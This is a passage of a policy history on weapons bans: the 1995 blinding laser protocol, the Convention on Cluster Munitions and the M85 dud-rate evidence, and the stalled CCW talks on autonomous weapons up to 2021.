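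Revulsion at blinding probably mattered, though it had existed in 1986 without persuading governments to act. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and medical and veterans' groups joined its campaign. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out that the law forbids a laser that blinds a soldier but allows one that burns the soldier to death. This makes the ban look inconsistent as a measure against suffering, but such inconsistency was not unusual, since governments had also outlawed poisoned weapons and certain bullets while allowing many weapons that kill as painfully.

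Campaigners achieved most in the United States, whose objection was the main obstacle. Human Rights Watch revealed the programmes, members of Congress used its report to press Perry, and he changed the policy three weeks before the conference. The campaigners' task was easier because the Pentagon had no arsenal to destroy and only had to cancel an order. The landmine campaign brought about the conference but left it little time for lasers, which is one reason the protocol does not ban production.

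Sceptics can fairly say that governments gave up something they hardly wanted, which supports Royse's 1928 view that conferences abolish only weapons of little use. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, distinguishes weapons that states can readily agree to limit from those they cannot. Blinding lasers belong in the first group because nobody depended on them and states could ban them without losing the lasers they valued. This is why writers disagree about whether the ban is a useful model for autonomous weapons.

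Despite the weapons' low military value, the army had signed a contract and planned to spend $275 million on the LCMS, and Norinco was looking for foreign buyers. The next review of LCMS production was due in early 1997, and the next CCW review conference was expected about five years after Vienna. If the United States had kept opposing a ban through October 1995, the army could have had many of its 2,500 weapons by the time states met again. Its infantry would have trained with them, a manufacturer would have depended on the orders, and other armies would have had a reason to buy their own.

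The landmine talks suggest how much harder agreement might have been if armies had already fielded blinding lasers. Those talks were held at the same conference under the same consensus rule, but armies already held and used mines. Delegates deadlocked on mines in Vienna and needed two more sessions to agree, in May 1996, on tighter restrictions that fell short of a total ban. Armies also found mines more useful than blinding lasers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from existing stocks and how much from military value.

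An earlier negotiation would probably have failed. Most governments ignored Sweden from 1973 to 1988 because they did not believe blinding lasers were coming, and they took the weapons seriously only when companies were ready to sell them. That left a period of months when governments believed in the danger and purchases were still small enough to cancel. The protocol was ready in time largely because Sweden and the ICRC had spent years gathering evidence and drafting text before anyone else was interested.

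## Cluster munitions and the treaty made outside the CCW, 1999 to 2026

Armies had used cluster munitions for decades before governments began serious talks about them, so these weapons, unlike blinding lasers, could not be banned before deployment. Each shell, rocket or bomb opens in the air and releases smaller bombs, called submunitions or bomblets. Some do not explode on landing and can kill people years later. The share that fails to explode is called the dud rate.

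More cluster munitions fell on Laos than on any other country. According to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026), about 270 million submunitions fell there between 1964 and 1973, and roughly 30 per cent failed, leaving some 80 million in the ground. An ICRC factsheet (2008) puts the number of unexploded submunitions at 9 to 27 million, based on dud rates of 10 to 30 per cent. That implies only about 90 million were dropped, so the estimates differ mainly over how many submunitions fell.

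The United States also developed new types quickly. In the spring of 1968 its army ordered cluster shells for the 16-inch guns of the battleship *New Jersey*, and they were ready in about six months, according to the foreword to *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009), a history of the eventual ban published by a UN research institute. In the 1970s Sweden and several other governments proposed a ban on cluster weapons designed to kill people, at the expert conferences in Lucerne and Lugano that also discussed lasers. The military powers would not accept it, and the CCW of 1980 contained no rule on cluster munitions.

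### The CCW route, 1999 to 2006

NATO aircraft dropped nearly 300,000 submunitions during the Kosovo war of 1999. In December of that year Human Rights Watch called for a worldwide moratorium on their use. Governments with large stocks did not take up the idea. The ICRC then proposed a CCW protocol on explosive remnants of war (unexploded or abandoned ordnance), which more of these governments could accept. The parties set up an expert group in December 2001 and adopted Protocol V on 28 November 2003.

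Protocol V mainly covers cleanup after fighting. Whoever controls the territory must mark and clear the remnants, and a state that fired munitions into territory it does not control must help where feasible. As far as practicable, armed forces must also record what they fired and where, and pass this on to those clearing the area. Steps to make munitions more reliable are voluntary. The protocol does not prohibit any weapon, and its main duties do not cover remnants that were already in the ground when a state joined. Under the protocol, Laos could ask for help with its duds, but no country had to remove them.

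While delegates worked on this text, American aircraft dropped about 250,000 submunitions on Afghanistan, and American and British forces used close to two million in Iraq. Campaigners formed the Cluster Munition Coalition in November 2003, the same month states adopted Protocol V.

Israel's 34-day war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006 drew much more attention to cluster munitions. Clearance officials estimated that Israel fired around four million submunitions into southern Lebanon, most of them old American models. Jan Egeland, the UN's humanitarian chief, said that about 90 per cent of the strikes came in the last 72 hours, when everyone knew a ceasefire was near. Between the ceasefire and January 2008, duds killed or injured at least 192 civilians and 29 clearance workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon*.

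The CCW's third review conference met in Geneva that November. Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement on cluster munitions. Under the consensus rule they needed the agreement of the main military powers, which would accept only another round of expert discussions. On the last day, 17 November, Norway announced that it would invite willing governments to Oslo to start work on a treaty. Protocol V had entered into force five days earlier.

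### The one per cent claim

By then some governments thought that engineers had already solved the problem. Armies had their own reasons to want fewer duds. StrategyPage's *Artillery* (1999), an item on a military news site, recalled that in the Gulf War of 1991 American troops took casualties from unexploded bomblets when they overran positions their own artillery had shelled. It reported that Israel and Germany had brought their dud rates below one per cent by paying for a better fuze, at ten to fifteen dollars per submunition, with a backup that destroyed the bomblet if it did not explode on impact.

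The best-known model, the Israeli M85, weighs 292 grams, and a standard 155 mm artillery shell holds 49 of them. The shell opens a few hundred metres above the ground, and its spin scatters the bomblets and helps to arm them. Each should explode when it lands. If it doesn't, a small delay fuse should burn down and set off the charge. In the talks that Norway started, Britain proposed banning only cluster munitions without self-destruct mechanisms. Other governments wanted to add a maximum dud rate, such as one per cent. At least 22 states held bomblets like the M85, in much smaller numbers than the older kinds.

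King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, tested the claim against what clearance teams had found. Colin King had been a British army bomb disposal officer, Ove Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Grethe Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and campaigned against cluster munitions. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study.

Britain fired 102,802 M85 bomblets in southern Iraq in 2003, and its commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74 per cent, which would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian officer who surveyed the area remembered two to four duds per shell, which would mean a failure rate of 4 to 8 per cent, or 4,000 to 8,000 duds, but nobody had kept systematic records.

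The evidence from Lebanon was better. Clearance organisations had reported 107 places that Israel had hit with the M85 or a nearly identical bomblet that had no self-destruct mechanism. The researchers photographed the bomblets to tell the two apart and confirmed the M85 at 19 sites. They studied six of these in detail, and at four a specially trained team searched both the surface and the soil below it. At three sites they established firm dud rates of at least 9.6 per cent, 11.5 per cent and 12.2 per cent. At the others they could say only that the rate was well above one per cent. On one patch of 50 by 50 metres, for instance, they found at least 20 duds. To leave that many duds at a one per cent failure rate, about 40 shells would have had to land there, and the ground showed no sign of that.

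The sample was small and biased towards failure, because clearance organisations would never have received a report of a place where every M85 exploded. The study acknowledges this bias and does not present its 10 per cent as an average for the whole war. Israel did not release its firing records, which could have established the average. Another clearance group estimated a failure rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent at a different site after an incomplete search. Chris Clark, who ran the UN's clearance programme in southern Lebanon, put the average at 6 per cent or more, according to Inter Press Service.

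Other choices made the estimates lower. The researchers left out shells that had failed to open properly, which removed 43 duds at one site. The conditions also favoured the weapon, since the ammunition was fairly new and well stored, the ground was mostly hard, and the Israeli gunners were not under fire. A true average failure rate of 5 or 6 per cent would still have been several times what manufacturers claimed, so the study's main conclusion does not depend on the exact figure.

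Tests had missed the problem partly because they took place on hard ground, where the impact fuze usually works and the backup is rarely needed. Many of the duds in Lebanon showed damage from before landing. The shell had crushed the fuze as it pushed the bomblets out, excessive spin had broken a component, or one bomblet had struck another. A bomblet that has not armed cannot explode on impact or destroy itself afterwards, so the same fault disabled both systems.

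A percentage limit on duds was therefore a poor basis for a treaty. Inspectors examining stored bomblets could confirm that they had self-destruct mechanisms but could not determine their dud rate in combat, and the available tests underestimated it. Some manufacturers also quoted a "hazardous dud rate", 0.06 per cent for the M85, which counted only armed duds, although rough handling could arm the others and set them off. Even a true dud rate of one per cent would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon and about 200,000 after the Gulf War of 1991.

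### The Oslo Process

Norway's conference on 22 and 23 February 2007 drew 49 governments. All but Japan, Poland and Romania promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 that would prohibit the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The declaration did not say which munitions these were, which let governments with very different views join, including several that hoped to keep part of their stocks.

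Further meetings followed in Lima, Belgrade, Vienna and Wellington. A small group of states that favoured a strong treaty, including Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru, organised the work. Campaigners and survivors took part. Borrie, who followed the process as a researcher and himself had Norwegian funding, thinks the independent research that Norway and others paid for changed how governments discussed the weapon. Drafts began by defining all cluster munitions as prohibited and left a blank space for exceptions, so a government that wanted to keep a model had to show that it did not cause unacceptable harm. In the CCW, by contrast, supporters of a rule had to persuade every government that existing law was inadequate.

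Only governments that had endorsed a declaration at Wellington in February 2008 could take part fully in the final negotiations in Dublin, though others could attend as observers. The rules allowed delegates to adopt the treaty by a two-thirds majority if they failed to agree, but they did not need to vote. After two weeks of talks, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 30 May 2008, fifteen months after the Oslo meeting.

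The Convention prohibits cluster munitions as a class, including those that self-destruct. Norwegian People's Aid says the M85 study informed the negotiations, though it was a partner in the study and has a reason to stress the study's influence. Britain's conduct supports the claim. It had defended the M85 for years by citing the tests, but on 28 May the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would withdraw it from service. Pressure from campaigners and other governments must also have influenced Brown, but by then the M85 was hard to defend on technical grounds.

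The Convention's definition of a cluster munition excludes any munition with fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and designed to find and attack a single target, with both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that makes it harmless if that mechanism fails. A munition must meet all these conditions, and the M85 meets none. The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells that each release two submunitions with sensors that search for armoured vehicles, meet them all. Supporters of the exclusion argued that two such submunitions could not blanket an area or leave thousands of duds. The argument about numbers is reasonable, but the states had little combat evidence on reliability, and the M85 study had deliberately excluded such weapons.

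American allies won another concession, on joint military operations. The United States stayed away from Dublin but worried that its allies' soldiers might be prosecuted for fighting alongside American units that used cluster munitions. Article 21 allows parties to join operations with states outside the treaty, as long as they do not use the weapon themselves or expressly request its use when the choice of munitions is theirs alone. Campaigners disliked the clause, but several NATO members might not have signed without it.

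Ninety-four states signed in Oslo that December, and the Convention took effect on 1 August 2010. Parties have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, with extensions available. The Convention has no routine inspections and relies on annual reports.

### The rival CCW draft, 2007 to 2011

In November 2007 the Oslo meeting also led the CCW's parties to give their experts a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions, which they had refused a year earlier. The United States supported negotiating in the CCW because the talks there included Russia, China and the other large holders. In 2008 it also adopted a national policy of ending, after 2018, its use of cluster munitions with a dud rate above one per cent.

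By the fourth review conference, in November 2011, the experts had a draft that differed sharply from the Convention.

| | Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | CCW draft (2011) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made before 1980 | Banned | Banned |
| Made since 1980, with a safeguard such as a self-destruct mechanism | Banned | Allowed |
| Made since 1980, without such a safeguard | Banned | Usable for up to 12 more years |
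| Sensor-fuzed weapons with very few submunitions | Allowed | Allowed |
| Main military powers | Outside | Largely willing to join |

The cut-off date was a compromise about stocks and had little to do with harm, since a bomblet from 1981 could be just as unreliable as one from 1979. By 2011 every weapon covered by the immediate ban was over thirty years old, and armies would have had to replace or discard many of them anyway. Supporters replied that the ban would still cover a large number of weapons. The United States said that the draft would immediately ban more than two million of its own cluster munitions, containing over 100 million submunitions, which no other treaty would cover.

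Opponents objected that a treaty which expressly permitted the M85 and its successors would make such weapons acceptable again, three years after more than a hundred states had outlawed them. They also feared that governments might join the weaker treaty and treat that as enough. On 25 November, the last day, fifty states declared that they could not accept the text. Because adopting the protocol required consensus, their refusal blocked it, and the conference ended without a mandate to continue. Opponents of a ban had used the same rule to block negotiations in 2006.

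### Use and transfers since the ban

The parties have largely complied with the Convention. According to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaign's annual survey, 42 of them have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions holding 179 million submunitions. Only about half of the parties regularly submit their annual reports. Human Rights Watch (2026) counts 112 parties and 12 signatories, and reports no confirmed use by a party since 2008.

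Only the case of Mali, a party to the treaty, could change this. Somebody used cluster munitions there in May 2026. Mine Action Review, which monitors clearance work, thinks Africa Corps, the Russian force supporting the Malian army, may have supplied them. It argues that Mali would be responsible even if foreign personnel had fired them.

Among states outside the Convention, the war in Ukraine has brought the weapon back into large-scale use. Russia has used old stocks and new models since 2022, and Ukraine has also used cluster munitions. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). It defended the first by saying that the shells had a dud rate of no more than 2.35 per cent. Norwegian People's Aid, drawing on its clearance work, put a realistic rate at 20 per cent or more for the M42 and M46 bomblets inside,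 the same types Israel had used in Lebanon (*NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*). Ukraine justified accepting the shells by saying that it was short of ordinary ones and that any duds would fall on its own land, which it intended to clear.

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Thailand used them in its border conflict with Cambodia in 2025, and Iran fired them at Israel in 2026. A Cambodian official quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) claimed that Thai forces had fired six to seven million submunitions, including M85s. That number is hard to believe because it exceeds the estimate for Lebanon and would have required some 70,000 artillery shells if each held the usual 88 bomblets.

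In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions from Turkish stocks, through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. Bulgaria is a party to the Convention, which forbids assisting in transfers, so the plan will show whether Bulgaria enforces the rule on its own firms. In 2017 the United States dropped its promise to give up models with dud rates above one per cent. It has also started buying cluster munitions again, under a three-year contract that an Israeli supplier signed in September 2025.

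Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 6 September 2024 and left the Convention on 6 March 2025, citing national security and, in effect, the threat from Russia. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, it was the first state to leave a humanitarian arms control treaty. At least 47 countries condemned the decision. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then left the 1997 treaty against landmines. After Lithuania's notice, Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study to rebut renewed claims that a submunition could achieve a one per cent failure rate in combat.

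The parties held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. A draft declaration circulated in July, the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026), regretted Lithuania's exit, warned that it might set a precedent and acknowledged that membership had grown more slowly than expected. The conference agreed on a five-year action plan, and CEOBS welcomed its stronger environmental provisions in *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026).

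### The price of leaving the CCW

The main drawback of the Oslo Process is that its treaty does not bind the states with the most cluster munitions. Eighteen countries still produce them or reserve the right to, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Ukraine and both Koreas, and none is a party. The treaty's parties have destroyed 179 million submunitions, equal to about a quarter of the 728 million the Pentagon reported holding in 2004.

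Campaigners answer that the treaty also influences states that have not joined. Article 36's *Preventing human suffering from cluster bombs*, written five years after the Convention took effect, says there is "little doubt" that the Convention made the use of cluster munitions much less likely. This is plausible for the parties. Britain, for example, had fired cluster munitions in Kosovo and Iraq and has since destroyed its stock. The evidence that the Convention influences other states has weakened since 2022. In December 2025, 138 states voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the Convention, including 25 that had not joined it, but the United States voted against the resolution for the first time, alongside Russia.

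The unwilling states were not close to accepting a similar ban in the CCW, so the willing states did not forfeit one by negotiating on their own. The United States, Russia and China refused even to negotiate in 2006, and their best offer, a 2011 draft, would have protected every self-destructing model. The real alternative to the Convention was therefore something like that draft. It would have retired many old weapons that their owners can now keep, which is a real loss. But it would have done little to limit the use of cluster munitions in Ukraine. The M864, an American shell at the centre of the dispute over the 2023 transfers, dates from 1987, after the draft's cut-off, and the twelve-year grace period would have run until at least 2024. Russia could have relied on the same cut-off and grace period.

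The two treaties might have coexisted, as the CCW's landmine rules do with the 1997 ban, and the fifty states that blocked the draft gave up a chance to bind the large holders to some limits. They had some reason to fear that the draft would legitimise newer models, because governments were already using the one per cent claim to defend them. The central dispute over proposals to take autonomous weapons out of the CCW is also whether a weak rule for everyone does more good than a strong rule for some.

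Armies fired some six million submunitions in Afghanistan, Iraq and Lebanon in the nine years between the 1999 call for a moratorium and the Dublin text. A faster conference would probably have prevented few of these strikes, since the United States and Israel, which fired almost all of the submunitions, opposed a ban throughout. The delay also did not make a ban harder to achieve among the states that eventually accepted one. The evidence from Lebanon made it possible to reject an exemption for self-destructing bomblets, which a treaty written in 2001 would quite likely have contained.

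## Talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2021

In November 2013, two years after their talks on cluster munitions collapsed, the parties to the CCW agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Campaigners wanted a ban before armies adopted such weapons widely, and they took the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as their model. By the end of 2021 the parties had agreed on eleven general principles but had not agreed to negotiate a rule.

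### How the subject reached the CCW

The public debate began in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*. They cited predictions by military and robotics experts that machines able to choose and attack targets on their own could arrive within 20 to 30 years, and asked governments to ban them in advance. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. According to Goose's *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, its founders modelled it on the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. In May Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, presented a report on such weapons to the Human Rights Council.

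Angela Kane, then the UN's disarmament chief, recalls urging member states to move autonomous weapons from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, where she thought the subject belonged. Sixteen countries there supported taking it up in the CCW. In November 2013 the French ambassador who chaired the CCW's annual meeting proposed three days of informal talks on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems".

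Mia Gandenberger of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will described the argument over that phrase (Gandenberger, 2013, *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*). Cuba wanted to delete "emerging technologies". Israel and the United States refused, and China then suggested adding "existing" technologies. The parties kept the original wording, which suited governments that wanted to keep their current weapons out of the talks. They added a fourth day and adopted the mandate on 15 November, six months after Heyns spoke.

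### Eight years of meetings

Two years later, Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* proposed that states spend at least three weeks on the subject in 2016, agree that December to negotiate, and conclude a ban within one or two years. The parties scheduled five days for 2016. That December they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), but authorised it only to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that states left the mandate broad on purpose, because after three years of informal talks they still disagreed about the nature of the problem.

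The decisions setting up the informal meetings and UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* give the following meeting days.

| Year | Meeting | Days | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Informal | 4 | Report by the chair |
| 2015 | Informal | 5 | Agreement to meet again |
| 2016 | Informal | 5 | Review conference creates the GGE |
| 2017 | GGE | 5 | Consensus report |
| 2018 | GGE | 10 | Ten "possible" guiding principles |
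| 2019 | GGE | 7, plus 3 informal | Eleven guiding principles |
| 2020 | GGE | 10 planned, none listed by UNODA | Pandemic disrupts the talks |
| 2021 | GGE | 20 | No substantive report |

The listed sessions, without the informal days of 2019, come to 56 days, or about eleven working weeks in eight years.

Delegates spent many of these days on general statements and returned to nearly the same agenda every year: what the weapons were, what role humans should play, what armies might do with the technology and what policy to adopt. Procedure also took up time. The March 2019 session opened with a dispute over the agenda, including a proposal to shorten the discussion of the human role, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019). France complained that the informal sessions that year had no interpreters. In 2019, delegates mainly produced a revision of the previous year's ten principles,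 removing the word "possible" and adding an eleventh principle.

States then argued for months over the schedule for 2020 and 2021. Almost all wanted 30 days of meetings, but Russia alone insisted on 20, citing the CCW's poor finances. The parties settled on 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021. Russia also opposed adding the word "development" to the group's mandate to clarify and consider the rules, but gave way. During the pandemic, it blocked CCW work until April 2021 (Hertwig, 2022).

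### The eleven guiding principles

Most of the principles restate obligations that states already had. International humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit how armies fight, applies fully to autonomous weapons. States must ensure accountability for developing and using these weapons, within a responsible chain of command. They must also determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Under the principle added in 2019, interaction between humans and machines should ensure that weapons are used lawfully, but the form and timing of that interaction are left open.

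Under other principles, states should consider safeguards against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists, assess and reduce risks while designing and testing weapons, and consider how the technology might help armies obey the law. Policymakers should not treat the machines as human or hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The final principle describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject.

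None of the eleven guiding principles prohibits a weapon or sets a minimum degree of human control. Article 36 (2019) pointed out that France and Germany nevertheless presented the same list as a political declaration. This gave the two governments a diplomatic result without any new commitment from the states building the weapons.

### Competing definitions

The United States already had a definition in the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it chooses and attacks targets by itself after activation, even when a person supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, though it may find and track them itself. Homing missiles that need no guidance after launch can count as semi-autonomous.

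In Geneva, however, the United States opposed adopting any definition. Its 2017 paper, *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argued that a definition sets the scope of a rule, so writing one before agreeing on a rule would turn the talks into a negotiation over what to ban. It also argued that the law was concerned with how people used a weapon, so the sophistication of the software mattered no more to the law than whether a rocket burned solid or liquid fuel.

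Russia wanted a definition that covered only future weapons. Russia (2018) complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", since nobody was yet operating such weapons. It wanted to exclude drones and all existing highly automated systems. It also objected to defining the weapons by their ability to identify and strike targets, because that would include systems already in service. The Russian defence ministry's own working definition excluded munitions, which would seem to leave out a drone that searches for a target and then crashes into it.

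On 13 April 2018 China said it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. To meet China's definition, a weapon had to be lethal, operate without any human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Kania (2018) observed in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a weapon with a shutdown mechanism, or one that could distinguish soldiers from civilians, would fall outside this definition. Armies have little reason to build a weapon they cannot stop, and the law already forbids indiscriminate ones, so a ban on these terms would have barely restricted China. The Chinese military's dictionary defined an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that automatically pursues,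 distinguishes and destroys targets. On the day of the announcement, China's air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms.

Many participants agreed that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but drew different conclusions. Human Rights Watch took this as a reason to ban them quickly, and by 2015 it thought they were years away, not decades. Russia used the same claim to keep existing weapons out of the talks. The European Union told the group in 2018 that such weapons "do not exist yet" and said the subject did not include automated and remotely operated systems, according to EEAS, its diplomatic service.

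In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2015) argued that the debate lacked a coherent definition of autonomous weapons and proposed one based on a weapon's ability to select and engage targets from information it gathers. By that definition, armies were already using autonomous weapons. Much of the dispute over whether such weapons already existed was about words, since Human Rights Watch reserved "fully autonomous" for weapons without meaningful human control. But the definition determined whether a treaty would be preventive or would require armies to give up weapons they already used.

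### Control or judgement

Campaigners wanted states to guarantee "meaningful human control" over targeting and the use of force, as Stop Killer Robots' *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013) put it. The American directive instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Requiring "meaningful" control could lead to different rules from requiring "appropriate" judgement. Control suggests that a person can direct or stop a particular attack. A commander could exercise judgement earlier, by deciding that a weapon is suitable for an area and launching it, without any further say in what it strikes. The word "appropriate" also lets each government decide how much judgement a situation needs. But "meaningful" is vague too, and its supporters disagreed about what it required. According to the UN's *Chair's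 summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), some delegations wanted people to be able to intervene after activation. Others replied that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene, and that many weapons in service do not allow supervision in real time.

Most states preferred "human control". The United States had the phrase removed as a stand-alone term from the group's 2019 report, over protests from Brazil and Costa Rica. The phrase again failed to gain consensus in 2021, when Canada and Israel also opposed it.

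### Why autonomy is hard to fence off

Negotiators in 1995 could ban lasers "specifically designed" to blind because that purpose set them apart from rangefinders, even where the hardware was similar. Autonomy has no single purpose that a ban could name in the same way. A ship's defences may need to fire automatically at incoming missiles because a person would react too slowly, and another weapon may use the same ability to hunt people.

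The UN's Group of Governmental Experts accepted in 2018 that autonomy is a spectrum, that views of it change as technology advances, and that one weapon's functions can differ in how autonomous they are (UN's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2018). For example, a drone may navigate by itself but wait for an operator's approval before attacking. Removing the approval step may require only a software change, which outsiders could not see.

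Law often draws lines across gradual properties, as the laser protocol did when it set a threshold for blindness. Drawing one for autonomy was harder because armies already owned weapons with many different degrees of it. A strict line would have outlawed missile defences that navies rely on. Greece wanted to exempt weapons that intercept missiles, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2*. A line as lenient as China's would have stopped almost nothing. In the laser talks, negotiators could draw the line between devices that armies already relied on and weapons they had not yet fielded.

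In 2021 France and Germany inspired a proposal to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that anyone could separate the two. Bruun, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, reports growing agreement that states should regulate how armies use the weapons instead of how autonomous the weapons are. Such rules could limit how long a weapon operates, where it goes and what it may attack, and commanders could follow them without a definition of full autonomy. It would still be very difficult for outsiders to check compliance.

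### The case for a treaty, a declaration or existing law

By April 2018, 26 states supported a ban on autonomous weapons, although China supported banning only their use (Stop Killer Robots, 2018). By November 2019, the number was 30. A wider group wanted some binding rules, and by 2021 it included the African Union's 55 members and the ICRC. Many of them argued that telling soldiers from civilians, or weighing civilian deaths against military gain, requires human judgement that nobody can delegate to a machine. Some feared that nobody would be accountable for unlawful killings, or that algorithms would repeat social biases when choosing targets. Austria, Brazil and Mexico also argued on ethical grounds that a person should directly decide to use force. Delegates also warned of arms races and of governments going to war more readily if their own soldiers were safer. Human Rights Watch (2016)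 wanted the ban adopted before the technology entered arsenals.

France and Germany preferred a political declaration, which would have no legal force but might lead to a code of conduct. Ireland, Italy and Switzerland also supported a declaration in November 2019, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020). France and Germany thought the agreed principles gave states a basis for a declaration, so they could act before deciding whether they needed a treaty. Several states accepted a declaration only as a step towards binding rules. In April 2018, France had joined Britain, Israel, Russia and the United States in explicitly rejecting negotiations on new law.

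Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States argued in 2019 that existing humanitarian law was sufficient because it covers every weapon, including new ones, and states can review a weapon's legality before adopting it. The American delegation also argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and so protect civilians, and that early rules might prevent such improvements. Russia gave the example of guided bombs, which miss less often than unguided ones. But a person usually chooses a guided bomb's target, so the example shows little about machines that choose their own. Austria objected that each state conducts legal reviews at its own discretion and that these reviews create no common standard.

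In 2021 the United States promoted a non-binding code of conduct, while Russia would accept a manual or a compilation of existing law but no new norms.

### Blinding lasers as a precedent

A 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum found the same concerns in the debates over blinding lasers and autonomous weapons: public conscience, danger to civilians, the spread of cheap weapons, unclear law and the protection of legitimate technology. Governments had also disagreed in 1995 about whether existing law covered blinding lasers. Sweden had argued that a general principle does not settle whether a particular new weapon is legal, and that a treaty needs to state the answer explicitly. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that autonomous weapons might transform warfare and that blinding lasers would not have, but thought this made an early ban more urgent.

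Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the same difference made a ban less likely. Drawing on earlier bans and on Watts's similar study, Crootof listed twelve conditions that help a ban succeed, such as an ineffective weapon, available alternatives, a narrow scope and visible violations. Autonomous weapons clearly met only one, public campaigning. Armies were already using them, and nobody had agreed on what a ban would cover. Nothing else could match them where a human would react too slowly, whereas lasers that only dazzled could often replace those that blinded. Crootof still wanted new regulation, ideally a framework treaty with separate protocols, and supported creating an expert group.

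Crootof had the better argument about the likelihood of a ban, though some of the twelve conditions depend on negotiators as well as on the weapon. Delegates could have chosen a narrow subject, such as weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed restrictions of that kind in 2021, but France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that such restrictions were legally feasible. Opposition was also broader than in 1995, when the United States was the only declared opponent. Five military powers rejected new law on autonomous weapons in 2018, so persuading one government would not have been enough.

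### The review conference of December 2021

Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, the Belgian chair of the 2021 talks, built them around a draft report that proposed banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others. It also proposed that the group "negotiate an instrument" from 2022, according to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021). India, Turkey and the United States called the accompanying political declaration premature. Russia wanted to renew the old mandate unchanged. On the final day, 8 December, a few countries, including Britain, India, Russia and the United States, used the consensus rule to remove the draft's substance. Pecsteen could issue the original draft only as his own summary.

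The review conference met from 13 to 17 December and gave the group ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The mandate cited the CCW's existing protocols as an example but did not authorise negotiations. More meeting time would probably not have led to a mandate to negotiate. Britain, Russia and the United States had rejected new law in 2018, and they still resisted it after the group's longest year of talks.

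Brazil, Chile and Mexico declared at the close of the conference that they were willing to seek a binding agreement elsewhere. Klare (2022) noted in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that they might turn to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. Campaigners had suggested the same route in 2019, as well as a separate process like the one that banned cluster munitions, but no state had yet offered to lead and pay for it.

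## Autonomous weapons in use while the talks continued, 2020 to 2026

While delegates in Geneva argued over whether autonomous weapons existed, armies began using drones that could carry out part of an attack without an operator. Such drones were common by August 2026, but experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026) knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people. Campaigners said that armies had already tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza, Stanciuc (2026) reported that November in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*. The two sides disagree mostly about how much of an attack a machine must decide to count as fully autonomous, and the evidence of how much the machine decided is much better for some cases than for others.

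### The Kargu-2 in Libya

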